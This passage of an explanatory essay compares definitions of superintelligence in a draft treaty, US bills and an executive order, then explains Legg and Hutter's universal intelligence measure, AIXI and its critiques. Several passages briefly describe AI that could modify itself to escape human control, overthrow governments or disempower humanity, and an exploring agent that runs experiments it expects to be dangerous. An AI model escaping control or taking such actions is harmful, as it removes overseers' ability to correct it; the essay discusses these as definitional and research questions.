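Scher and colleagues avoid the testing problem by limiting the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They would prefer limits based on what a system can do, but say that nobody can confidently predict this before training it. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. If someone exceeds these limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that the aim was to create an ASI.

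Inspectors can check such a numerical limit, and it leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "dangerously large". Outside monitored sites, the draft allows clusters with the computing power of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues compare their limits with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

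But the proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a poor substitute for the definition. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about three times that much computation to train, and nobody thinks it could destroy humanity. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low to allow for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had taken 9 × 10²⁴ two years earlier. The draft therefore also restricts research and lets officials change the limits.

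### A public statement and two American bills

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 takes a simpler approach, describing superintelligence in its preamble as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to Good's definition. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed the statement. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes its demand for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The description gives signatories a shared idea of what they oppose, but a court would need to know what counts as "significantly" and "essentially".

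American bills set a lower bar. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sets three conditions for an ASI. It must be able to work autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives, match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system that somebody could easily modify to meet all three conditions also counts.

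The U.S. Senate bill requires only that an ASI match people, so a system that most researchers call AGI could qualify. The condition on self-modification is harder to apply, because "potentially" and "plausibly" leave a lot to judgement. The definition has little practical effect, since the bill doesn't ban ASI. Developers' legal duties would begin when they use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a system, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty. They would then have to submit to a federal testing programme. Its staff would help Congress judge whether ASI was likely to arise and would propose responses, which could include nationalisation.

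The definition matters much more in the bill that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, because the bill would ban ASI permanently. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions. One covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The other covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

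A system only has to meet one of the two alternatives, so this definition is much broader than Hawley and Blumenthal's. A system that matched people at most tasks but couldn't modify itself would be an ASI under Sanders and Casar's definition but not under Hawley and Blumenthal's. "A broad range" is also weaker than "most". Some researchers already argue that current frontier models match people across a broad range of tasks, and a prosecutor who agreed could treat those models as illegal. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison, so developers would have good reason to want a more precise phrase.

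Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the bill as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", leaving out the word "match". This makes the definition seem narrower, so readers would expect the ban to apply later than it might under the wording in the summary. The difference may stay theoretical for now, because Cappelletti reports that the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

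### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the US government would start calling artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or SI. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* pointed out that the term already meant something else. In the same speech, Trump rejected calls for international supervision of the technology, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

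The White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) followed on 29 September. Giella reports that it defines Super Intelligence as whatever existing US law calls artificial intelligence. That law covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. By this definition, superintelligence has existed for decades, because an ordinary spam filter qualifies.

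Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. It gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

Official usage is now mixed. Giella found a State Department page that describes a programme as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for a large language model that has reached, or is close to, superintelligence in the older sense.

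Technology executives do not all use the term the same way either. Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, told Giella that adopting the word acknowledges where the industry is already heading. But he also defined superintelligence as surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field. Wang's warning about a machine a thousand times smarter than people uses the older meaning.

Some writers on AI safety have given up defending the meaning of "superintelligence". They propose "overwhelming superintelligence" for a machine so far beyond humanity as a whole that people could not hope to outthink it. "Superintelligence" could then describe weaker systems, such as one that is better than any single person but that people can still control. These writers expect the new phrase to keep its meaning longer because it is too clumsy for casual use.

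Others object that "overwhelming" describes the outcome of a contest rather than the machine's intelligence. A less intelligent machine could overwhelm a badly defended world, and some prefer to call such a machine "takeover-capable". Anyone who predicts when overwhelming superintelligence will arrive must therefore make assumptions about human defences as well as AI, as with the draft treaty's definition.

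### The same year, before and after

Systems could meet these definitions years apart, as in this imagined history. In 2035, a company builds a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks and can work alone for months, but cannot alter itself. In 2038, its successor can retrain itself in ways that might escape human control. By 2041, a later version clearly outperforms every individual at essentially all cognitive tasks. By 2044, it reliably does better than a whole research field, and in a tenth of the time. In 2046, it becomes able to defeat and destroy humanity.

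| Usage | When superintelligence arrives in this history |
|---|---|
| Trump's executive order | Decades before the order |
| Sanders and Casar | 2035 at the latest |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | 2038 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, preamble | 2041 |
| Genewein and colleagues | 2044 |
| Scher and colleagues, treaty text | 2046 |
| "Overwhelming superintelligence" | 2046 at the latest |

People in 2040 would agree about what the machines could do but disagree about whether superintelligence had arrived. A federal official following the executive order and a prosecutor applying the Sanders–Casar definition would say that it had. A signatory of the October 2025 statement would still be campaigning to prevent it. A forecast of superintelligence in 2040 would be five years too late by the Sanders–Casar definition and six years too early by the draft treaty's definition.

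AI could also meet the definitions in a different order. If a system became exceptionally good at designing viruses and breaking into computers by 2036, it might be able to destroy humanity while still being worse than people at most jobs. AI would then meet the treaty's definition before the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's, and five years before the statement's.

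## Universal intelligence: the formula and the ideal agent

Most of the definitions so far use people as the standard, but in the 2000s the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that doesn't. It gives an agent a single score between 0 and 1 for how well it does across every task a computer could set. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, based their continuum from AGI to UAI on this measure.

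### One sentence from seventy definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and looked for common features. In most of the definitions, intelligence is a property of an individual who interacts with an environment. It is related to success at some goal, and it involves adapting when the goal or the environment changes. Legg and Hutter combined these features into one definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

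Many other definitions list abilities instead. A statement signed by 52 experts, for example, mentions reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter's main paper on the measure, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), treats such abilities as causes of success. It leaves the list open because a machine might succeed through abilities that people don't have.

They also leave out efficiency, although several AI researchers had defined intelligence as making good use of limited time and computing power. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. An agent that took a century to choose each action could therefore score as highly as one that chose instantly. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, require an ASI to finish its work faster than people do.

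### Agents, environments and rewards

To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter use a standard framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. At each step, an agent sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because a tester can't assume that every agent understands language, which is also why animal trainers use food.

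Their simplest example is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses how many heads will come up. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is to always guess one. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up 64% of the time, and guessing two is better. The agent has to work out the bias from the results.

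The agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action for any history of actions, observations and rewards. The environment, written μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter put no limits on how the agent works inside, so it could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

They then need one number for how well an agent does in one environment, but which of two agents does better can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 in every later round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent leads 90 to 36. After 1,000 rounds, the explorer leads 936 to 900.

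The usual solution is to discount later rewards by a fixed percentage per round, but someone has to choose the percentage. At 5% per round, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks require more foresight than that. Legg and Hutter instead consider only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. How much early success matters then depends on the environment, and the agent's expected total reward, V(π, μ), always lies between 0 and 1.

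One of their examples shows why an agent must still look ahead. At a playground slide, an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for 16 times what resting would earn in that round. All the rewards halve each round, so the total stays below 1. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, even though climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice.

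### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. These environments can be random. A fair coin is included, for example, because a program can state that heads has a probability of one half. They exclude all other environments, partly because nobody could test an agent in one and partly because most of them have no pattern to learn.

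This leaves infinitely many environments. They can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter therefore give simpler environments more weight.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen reference machine. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a trillion random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can reproduce them. An environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

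The justification for the weights is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. When an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But 58 would also fit, because the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 58 for k = 1 to 5. The test rewards people for assuming the simpler pattern, and the weights, on average, reward agents for doing the same.

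That assumption can fail badly in a single environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game with twenty $10 notes, in which the player keeps a note for answering "yes" and loses it for answering "no". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player would be saying "yes" every time. But the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" at the thirteenth, and the player doesn't know this. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive by luck. A measure of intelligence should reward the reasonable answer, so it has to average over many games.

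An environment can be complex without being difficult. If an intricate world gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, even an agent that does nothing will succeed. Chess, by contrast, has rules that fit on a page, yet people have spent centuries learning to play it well. An environment's weight depends only on the length of its description, so a very hard problem with a short description gets a large weight.

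### The score, and a small example

An agent's universal intelligence, or Legg-Hutter score, is its expected reward in each environment multiplied by that environment's weight, added up over all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ is the Greek letter upsilon. In the theory, no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1. The score can't exceed 1 either.

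Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A specializes in the simplest one, and agent B does fairly well in all three.

| Complexity | Weight | A's reward | A's weighted reward | B's reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.6 | 0.150 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.7 | 0.0875 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.9 | 0.028 |
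| Score | | | 0.253 | | 0.266 |

B, the generalist, scores slightly higher than A. Without weights, B's average reward would be 0.73 and A's would be 0.40. The weights almost close that gap because A specialises in the environment with the largest weight. A would overtake B if it earned more than 0.95 there. B also needs its success in the most complex environment, since its score would otherwise fall to 0.2375.

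The same effect occurs in the full measure, which covers infinitely many environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) argues that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex.

Legg and Hutter check that the score ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random does badly in almost every environment. An agent does better if it keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats that action. This agent also scores higher than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion in 1997, because Deep Blue can only play chess. Remembering the last two rounds instead of one raises the score further, and so does planning two rounds ahead.

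Legg and Hutter are less sure how people would rank. A person should spot the pattern in a very simple environment. But much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input, and most computable environments look nothing like our surroundings. They suggest that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, and say that only experiments could settle the question.

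### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Hutter first described it in 2000, and he and Legg later derived the score from the ranking of agents that came with AIXI. AIXI ranks first because of how they built the measure, so its rank isn't independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence.

AIXI starts from a prediction method that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's first paper on AIXI, defines the prior probability of a string as the chance that a computer's output begins with that string when the computer is fed random coin flips as its program. A particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up, and a particular 20-bit program has a chance of about 1 in a million. Data that a short program can produce are therefore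 much more probable than data that only long programs can produce.

AIXI applies this prior to environments. Before it observes anything, it treats every program as a possible description of its world and gives each a weight that halves with every additional bit of the program's length. The Legg-Hutter score uses the same weights.

It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent faces two levers and only three programs are possible. In a 2-bit program, the left lever gives nothing. In a 3-bit program, the left lever gives 5 points and the right lever gives nothing. In a 5-bit program, the left lever gives 5 points and the right lever gives 10. The agent pulls the left lever and receives 5 points, which rules out the 2-bit program. The 3-bit and 5-bit programs have weights of 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of four to one, so the agent now gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%.

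Finally, AIXI plans. For each action it could take, it works through every possible response, every action it could take next, and so on up to a chosen horizon. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the whole procedure as one equation:

aₜ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds the weights of all programs q that fit the history so far and would produce a particular future. Here ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The brackets hold the total reward in that future. Each remaining Σ averages over what the environment might do in one round, and each "max" represents the agent choosing its best action in that round. The "arg max" at the front selects the action for the current round, t.

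AIXI tries new things without the special rule that many learning systems need, such as choosing a random action 10% of the time. In the lever example, a single pull of the right lever has an expected value of only 2 points, compared with a certain 5 from the left. With ten pulls remaining, staying with the left lever earns 50. Trying the right lever first gives a 20% chance of earning 100 in total and an 80% chance of earning nothing on that pull and then 45 from the left lever. The expected total is 56, so the experiment is worthwhile. With three pulls remaining, the same calculation gives 14 for the experiment and 15 for the left lever, so the agent stays with the left.

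AIXI explores only when it expects what it learns to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring, and it stops once it is sure enough about its environment. Genewein and colleagues contrast this with systems that earn a bonus for anything new, which may keep seeking novelty for its own sake.

### What "optimal" means

AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by Solomonoff's prior, but other agents can do better in some environments. In the lever example, if the right lever gives no reward, an agent that always pulls the left one gets more reward than AIXI.

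AIXI's strongest guarantee concerns prediction. Veness and colleagues adapt a proof by Hutter to show that the expected total squared error of its predictions over all time is at most K(μ) × ln 2. When K(μ) is 1,000 bits, this limit is about 693, so the squared error can exceed 0.01 in at most 69,300 rounds on average, however long the agent runs. The bound holds for any computable environment.

But an agent can predict well and still act badly, because the guarantee covers only the consequences of actions it takes. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) gives the example of a choice between heaven and hell. The agent's first action, 0 or 1, determines all its future rewards. In one environment, choosing 1 brings the maximum reward forever and choosing 0 brings none. In another, the results are reversed. No agent can do well in both, since it can't tell them apart before it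 chooses. An agent that chooses wrongly will soon predict its future perfectly, but it will never receive any reward.

Even when mistakes aren't permanent, learning to act can take far longer than learning to predict. Hutter imagines an environment where one answer is correct and all others earn nothing. With a million possible answers, any agent might have to try 999,999 wrong ones first. About 20 bits are enough to specify the correct answer, and the prediction bound for a 20-bit environment is only about 14.

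Hutter does prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Agents A and B in the table show how weak this condition is. Each does better than the other in some environment, so if they were the only two agents, both would be Pareto optimal.

A more useful result applies to classes of environment in which a single agent can learn to earn nearly the best possible average reward in every environment. These classes include many repeated games, and worlds in which an agent can always recover from its mistakes. Hutter reports that whenever such an agent exists for a class, an agent built like AIXI but with its hypotheses restricted to that class will also succeed. Legg and Hutter attribute the result more broadly to AIXI itself. For AIXI with its full set of hypotheses, Hutter wrote in 2003 only that "we expect"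 it to be universally optimal, and called this a claim.

All these results concern how much an agent learns from its experience, not how long it takes to compute. Hutter illustrates the difference with RSA, a widely used encryption method. A short program can break an RSA message by searching for the prime factors of the public key, so AIXI would need very little data to discover the method. Running that program on a large key would take an impossibly long time, but the theory doesn't count computing time.

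### Versions that a computer can run

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Hutter's first response was AIXItl, a version that considers only programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps per round. It first searches all mathematical proofs up to a certain length to find programs that provably never overestimate their expected reward. In each round, it runs all of these programs and takes the action recommended by the one that predicts the highest reward for itself.

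By this standard, AIXItl does at least as well as any other program within the same limits whose predictions can be proved. It takes about t × 2^l steps per round. With l set at 100 bits, roughly the size of a twelve-letter word, there are about 10³⁰ possible programs. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run each one for a single step, and the initial search for proofs would take much longer. AIXItl might also miss a good program if no proof of its quality can be found. Hutter thought a direct implementation would work for toy problems at best.

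In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness and colleagues gave up universality to build a practical agent, MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW). It replaces both impossible parts of AIXI. It considers a large family of decision trees instead of all programs. These trees predict the next bit of experience from up to 96 of the most recent bits, and the agent gives more weight to smaller trees. It also samples possible futures, concentrating on the promising ones, rather than working through them all. Depending on the problem, it needed between 250 and 25,000 samples per decision to play nearly as well as possible.

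They tested it on eight small problems and one very large one, without telling it the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the gold and loses 100 for opening the other. It can also give up 1 point to listen, which gives the tiger's correct position 85% of the time. After listening once, it would lose 6.5 points on average by opening the safer-looking door. If it hears the same thing twice, it would gain about 6.7 points on average by opening that door.

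Running on a single workstation, the agent came close to the best possible performance on this problem and seven others, including two mazes, noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and a three-card version of poker. It did at least as well as two other learning algorithms on every problem where they could be compared.

The very large problem was a version of the arcade game *Pac-Man* in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The next four moves alone allow about 5 × 10²¹ sequences of actions and observations, and the agent sampled 500 of them per move. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable.

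These results showed that the theory could guide the design of a working program, which had been in doubt. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) called the method the most powerful systematic approximation of AIXI so far. But the agent fell well short of AIXI. It needed 500,000 rounds of experience to master noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, and five million for the poker game. It also had to be forced to explore, because it couldn't plan far enough ahead to account for the benefit of exploring. In the *Pac-Man* test, it still chose about 37% of its moves at random after 100,000 rounds. Veness and colleagues set its memory length, planning horizon and rate of exploration separately for each problem, and thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

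### Large language models as universal predictors

Genewein and colleagues suggest that today's language models may be approaching the same ideal by another route. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text, and penalise it more heavily the lower the probability it assigned to the text that actually followed. A probability of 1/2 for the correct next word gives a penalty of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. These penalties add up to the number of bits needed to store the text using the model, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. Solomonoff's method is the best predictor on average over all computable sources.

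Legg and Hutter had discussed this connection in 2007, when the best programs could compress English text to about 1.5 bits per character and people could reach about 1. They thought that a program that compressed dialogue extremely well could pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person. They also noted the objection that it was unclear whether a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI.

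The newer argument is meant to supply the missing steps. A model trained on text from millions of sources has to infer from the first few lines what kind of source the text comes from, and adjust its predictions as the text continues. This resembles Bayesian updating, except that the network learns a shortcut during training and never has to list the hypotheses. Genewein and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that such training could, in principle, be extended to universal prediction. They also cite work showing that a predictor could do most of what AIXI does. Developers would then need to add planning and search to make it a general agent.

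Genewein and colleagues' argument assumes a network large and flexible enough, and a training method powerful enough to find the right settings. They leave open how well current agent software supplies the planning, and whether models learn some of it during later training with rewards. Today's models still have trouble learning continuously, handling very long contexts and planning reliably. Genewein and colleagues conclude that there may be no fundamental theoretical barrier between current methods and ASI, but describe their arguments as "neither complete nor conclusive". They also acknowledge that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

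Language models also weight sources differently from Solomonoff's prior. The prior favours sources with shorter programs, whereas a language model is trained on each kind of text as often as developers include it. A model could therefore predict what people write very well but still predict poorly in computable worlds that nobody has written about. This focus on human writing may make the model more useful to people, but it also means that success with text is limited evidence of progress towards universal intelligence.

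AIXI begins with no experience, so Genewein and colleagues say it is fair to compare it with a trained model only after AIXI has received the same training data. A specialised system might still win on a particular set of tests, but AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually as the tests become broader.

### A limit without a date

Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI theory to thermodynamics because it describes an ideal without explaining how to build it. Physicists can calculate the maximum efficiency of a heat engine, but they can't use that figure to predict when anyone will build an engine that comes close to it. To get a date from AIXI theory, a forecaster would need to know what score counts as human-level or superintelligent, how much computing power that score requires, and when that much computing power will be available.

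The theory provides none of these. Legg and Hutter could not say where people fall on the scale, and Genewein and colleagues deliberately set no score for AGI or ASI. They report that more computing power allows better approximations of AIXI. With brute-force methods, however, the computing power needed for each equal gain in score grows very rapidly, and nobody knows how much a cleverer method would save.

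Hutter's result for AIXItl comes closest to a prediction about machines that surpass people. He writes that if some program of limited length and running time can outperform human intelligence, AIXItl with the same limits will do so too, though more slowly by an enormous constant factor. The result does not depend on when the first such program appears, so it cannot support a predicted date such as 2040.

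## Objections to the universal measure

To reduce intelligence to a single number, Legg and Hutter had to decide how to measure simplicity, which worlds to include and what counts as success. Critics have challenged all three decisions, and Hutter co-wrote the most damaging criticism.

### The choice of reference machine

The weights in the score depend on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs each environment's description as a program. A programming language with a built-in command for circles can describe a world of circles in fewer symbols than a language without that command.

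Agents A and B from the earlier example show how much this can matter. On the first machine, their three environments took 2, 3 and 5 bits to describe, and B led A by 0.266 to 0.253. Suppose a second machine describes the same environments in 1, 4 and 5 bits.

| Bits on first machine | Bits on second machine | Weight on second machine | A's weighted reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
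| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.450 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 0.0125 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/32 | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| Score | | | 0.466 | 0.372 |

A now leads comfortably, although neither agent has changed and no description has grown or shrunk by more than one bit.

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the universal machine could change the ranking of agents. They replied that any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines lengthens an environment's description by at most the length of that program. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. But even a 20-bit translation program could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

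The choice of machine matters less for pure prediction, because a poor choice causes only a limited number of extra errors before the evidence corrects it. AIXI also has to act, and its actions determine what evidence it sees. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that a bad machine can therefore mislead AIXI indefinitely.

The main construction in "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" is the "dogmatic prior". For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing", there is a reference machine that gives a very high weight to one particular world. This world looks normal while the agent obeys the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. An AIXI using this machine might start out 99% sure that it lives in that world. Its expected reward for breaking the rule would then be at most about 0.01 on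 a scale from 0 to 1, so it obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying. It never discovers its mistake, because the punishing world and the normal one look identical until it disobeys.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI does worse than random guessing. An agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. AIXI follows a rule that gets only every third bit right, so it earns a third of the points, while random guessing would earn half.

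The same construction undermines the score. An AIXI built for one machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on another. For any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there is also a machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter further proved that every agent is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, so Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI has this property does not distinguish AIXI from other agents. For any agent and any rival that behaves differently, they can write a short environment that, from the first point where the two diverge, rewards the agent forever and gives the rival nothing. The ranking of any two agents that behave differently can therefore be reversed by changing the machine, as it was for A and B.

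Allowing only "natural" machines would be the obvious fix, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of one. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the machine itself. Hutter had also considered requiring a short translation program between the chosen machine and an agreed standard, but someone would still have to choose the standard, and the requirement wouldn't exclude every dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter estimate that the machine in the 99% example needs only about 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. Translating in the other direction takes a longer program, but a rule as simple as "do nothing" adds little to its length.

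Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a machine. He imagined moving at random from one machine to another, visiting easily imitated machines more often, and weighted each machine by its long-run share of the visits. The shares never settle to fixed values, so the method gives no weights.

Another repair changes the agent instead of the machine. An AIXI that is forced to explore will eventually break a dogmatic rule and learn from the result. Tor Lattimore designed such an agent, whose average performance approaches the best still available to it, whichever machine is used. However, it performs experiments that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent caught in an inescapable trap meets it by doing as well as any agent could from there.

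### A score that nobody can compute

Calculating an environment's complexity requires finding the shortest program that describes it. Suppose a 40-bit program works. There could be around a trillion shorter candidates to rule out, and some will run forever. No general method can tell which programs will eventually finish, so a candidate still running after a year might be about to produce the right description or might never produce anything. More searching can lower the estimate of complexity, but in general it can't prove that no shorter program exists.

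Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call a sequence random if no program can compress it significantly. Nobody can verify that a sequence meets this definition, so statisticians test for as many patterns as they can. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that counted as random.

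Four years later, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduced a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which avoids calculating complexity. The C-test, an earlier test built on similar theory, had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. The AIQ software instead writes environments at random, one bit at a time, which gives short programs more weight, and the agent's score is its average reward.

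The environments are programs in BF, a language with eight symbols. Legg and Veness added a ninth that produces random values. In each round, the agent acts and receives a reward between −100 and 100. The software discards any program that needs more than 1,000 steps in a round, which removes most of those that would never finish. It also runs each environment a second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

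Most agents were tested on 10,000 sampled programs. After 100,000 rounds per program, the agents ranked as expected from theory. The random agent came last, followed by one that tracked only the average reward from each action, then three versions of Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. MC-AIXI, the approximation of AIXI by Veness and colleagues, came first. It did relatively worse in shorter trials because it learned its more complex model of the world slowly. Giving it more time to plan raised its score, but more memory seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point.

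These results offer some reassurance about the choice of machine, since the ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on BF's tape or swapped the order of observations and rewards. But BF was the only language they tried, and these small variations are a milder test than the machines that Leike and Hutter later constructed. AIQ also discards slow programs, so it leaves out worlds that are simple to describe but take a long time to compute.

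### An agent outside its world

The theory treats AIXI as separate from the world it is trying to predict, and the two exchange only actions, observations and rewards. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer can run AIXI, so none of those environments contains AIXI itself. It could learn that destroying a certain computer would end all its rewards, but it could not represent that this computer was carrying out its computations.

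This causes a problem when two AIXIs interact, because each is part of the other's environment and the true environment is therefore missing from both lists of hypotheses. The usual guarantee that their predictions will become accurate no longer applies. Adding the missing agent to a list does not help. If the second AIXI adds the first as a hypothesis, its beliefs change and it may behave differently, so the first would need to add the new version of the second, and so on. A solution would require a list that already includes the agents that reason with it.

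Researchers had solved this problem by 2016 for agents that still treat themselves as separate from the world. They gave every agent access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. It avoids paradoxes by sometimes answering at random.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, go further and put the agent inside its world. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and its choices become evidence about similar agents.

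A game between two copies of the same AI shows the difference. Each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Under standard game theory, each copy should defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the other copy does. An embedded agent reasons that its copy will probably make the same choice. If it puts the probability of a match at p, it expects 3p points from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting, so it cooperates whenever p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

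Meulemans and colleagues show that the preference for simple hypotheses encourages this reasoning. Describing two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of one such agent takes little more than 1,000. A universe with similar agents therefore starts out more probable than one with equally complex but unrelated agents.

Like AIXI, the new agents are impossible to build. To predict one another consistently, they must all consult the same oracle, which in effect settles part of their agreement in advance. Dogmatic beliefs can also become worse, because an embedded agent may treat having broken a rule as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. How such an agent could safely rewrite its own program remains an open question.

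This is a bigger problem for AIXI than for the score. Real AI systems run on computers, so the sum over computable environments includes worlds full of AI systems and simulated people. An agent that deals badly with its equals loses some reward in those worlds. But the formula treats the agent as a fixed rule outside the environment, so it can't represent a world that damages or reprograms the agent. That matters if an ASI might run as millions of copies and help to improve its own design, as Genewein and colleagues expect.

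### Worlds and goals that nobody has

Even a perfectly calculated score might be a poor guide to how an agent would do in our world. If the shortest description of a world like ours took 1,000 bits, its weight in the score would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, so failing completely here would barely lower an agent's score.

Legg and Hutter answer a related objection, that the universe might not be computable. They point out that no known law of physics is uncomputable in their sense. For example, quantum computers are faster than ordinary ones at some tasks but can't compute anything that ordinary ones can't. Even if some physical process turned out to be uncomputable, a computable approximation would still be accurate in a huge range of situations.

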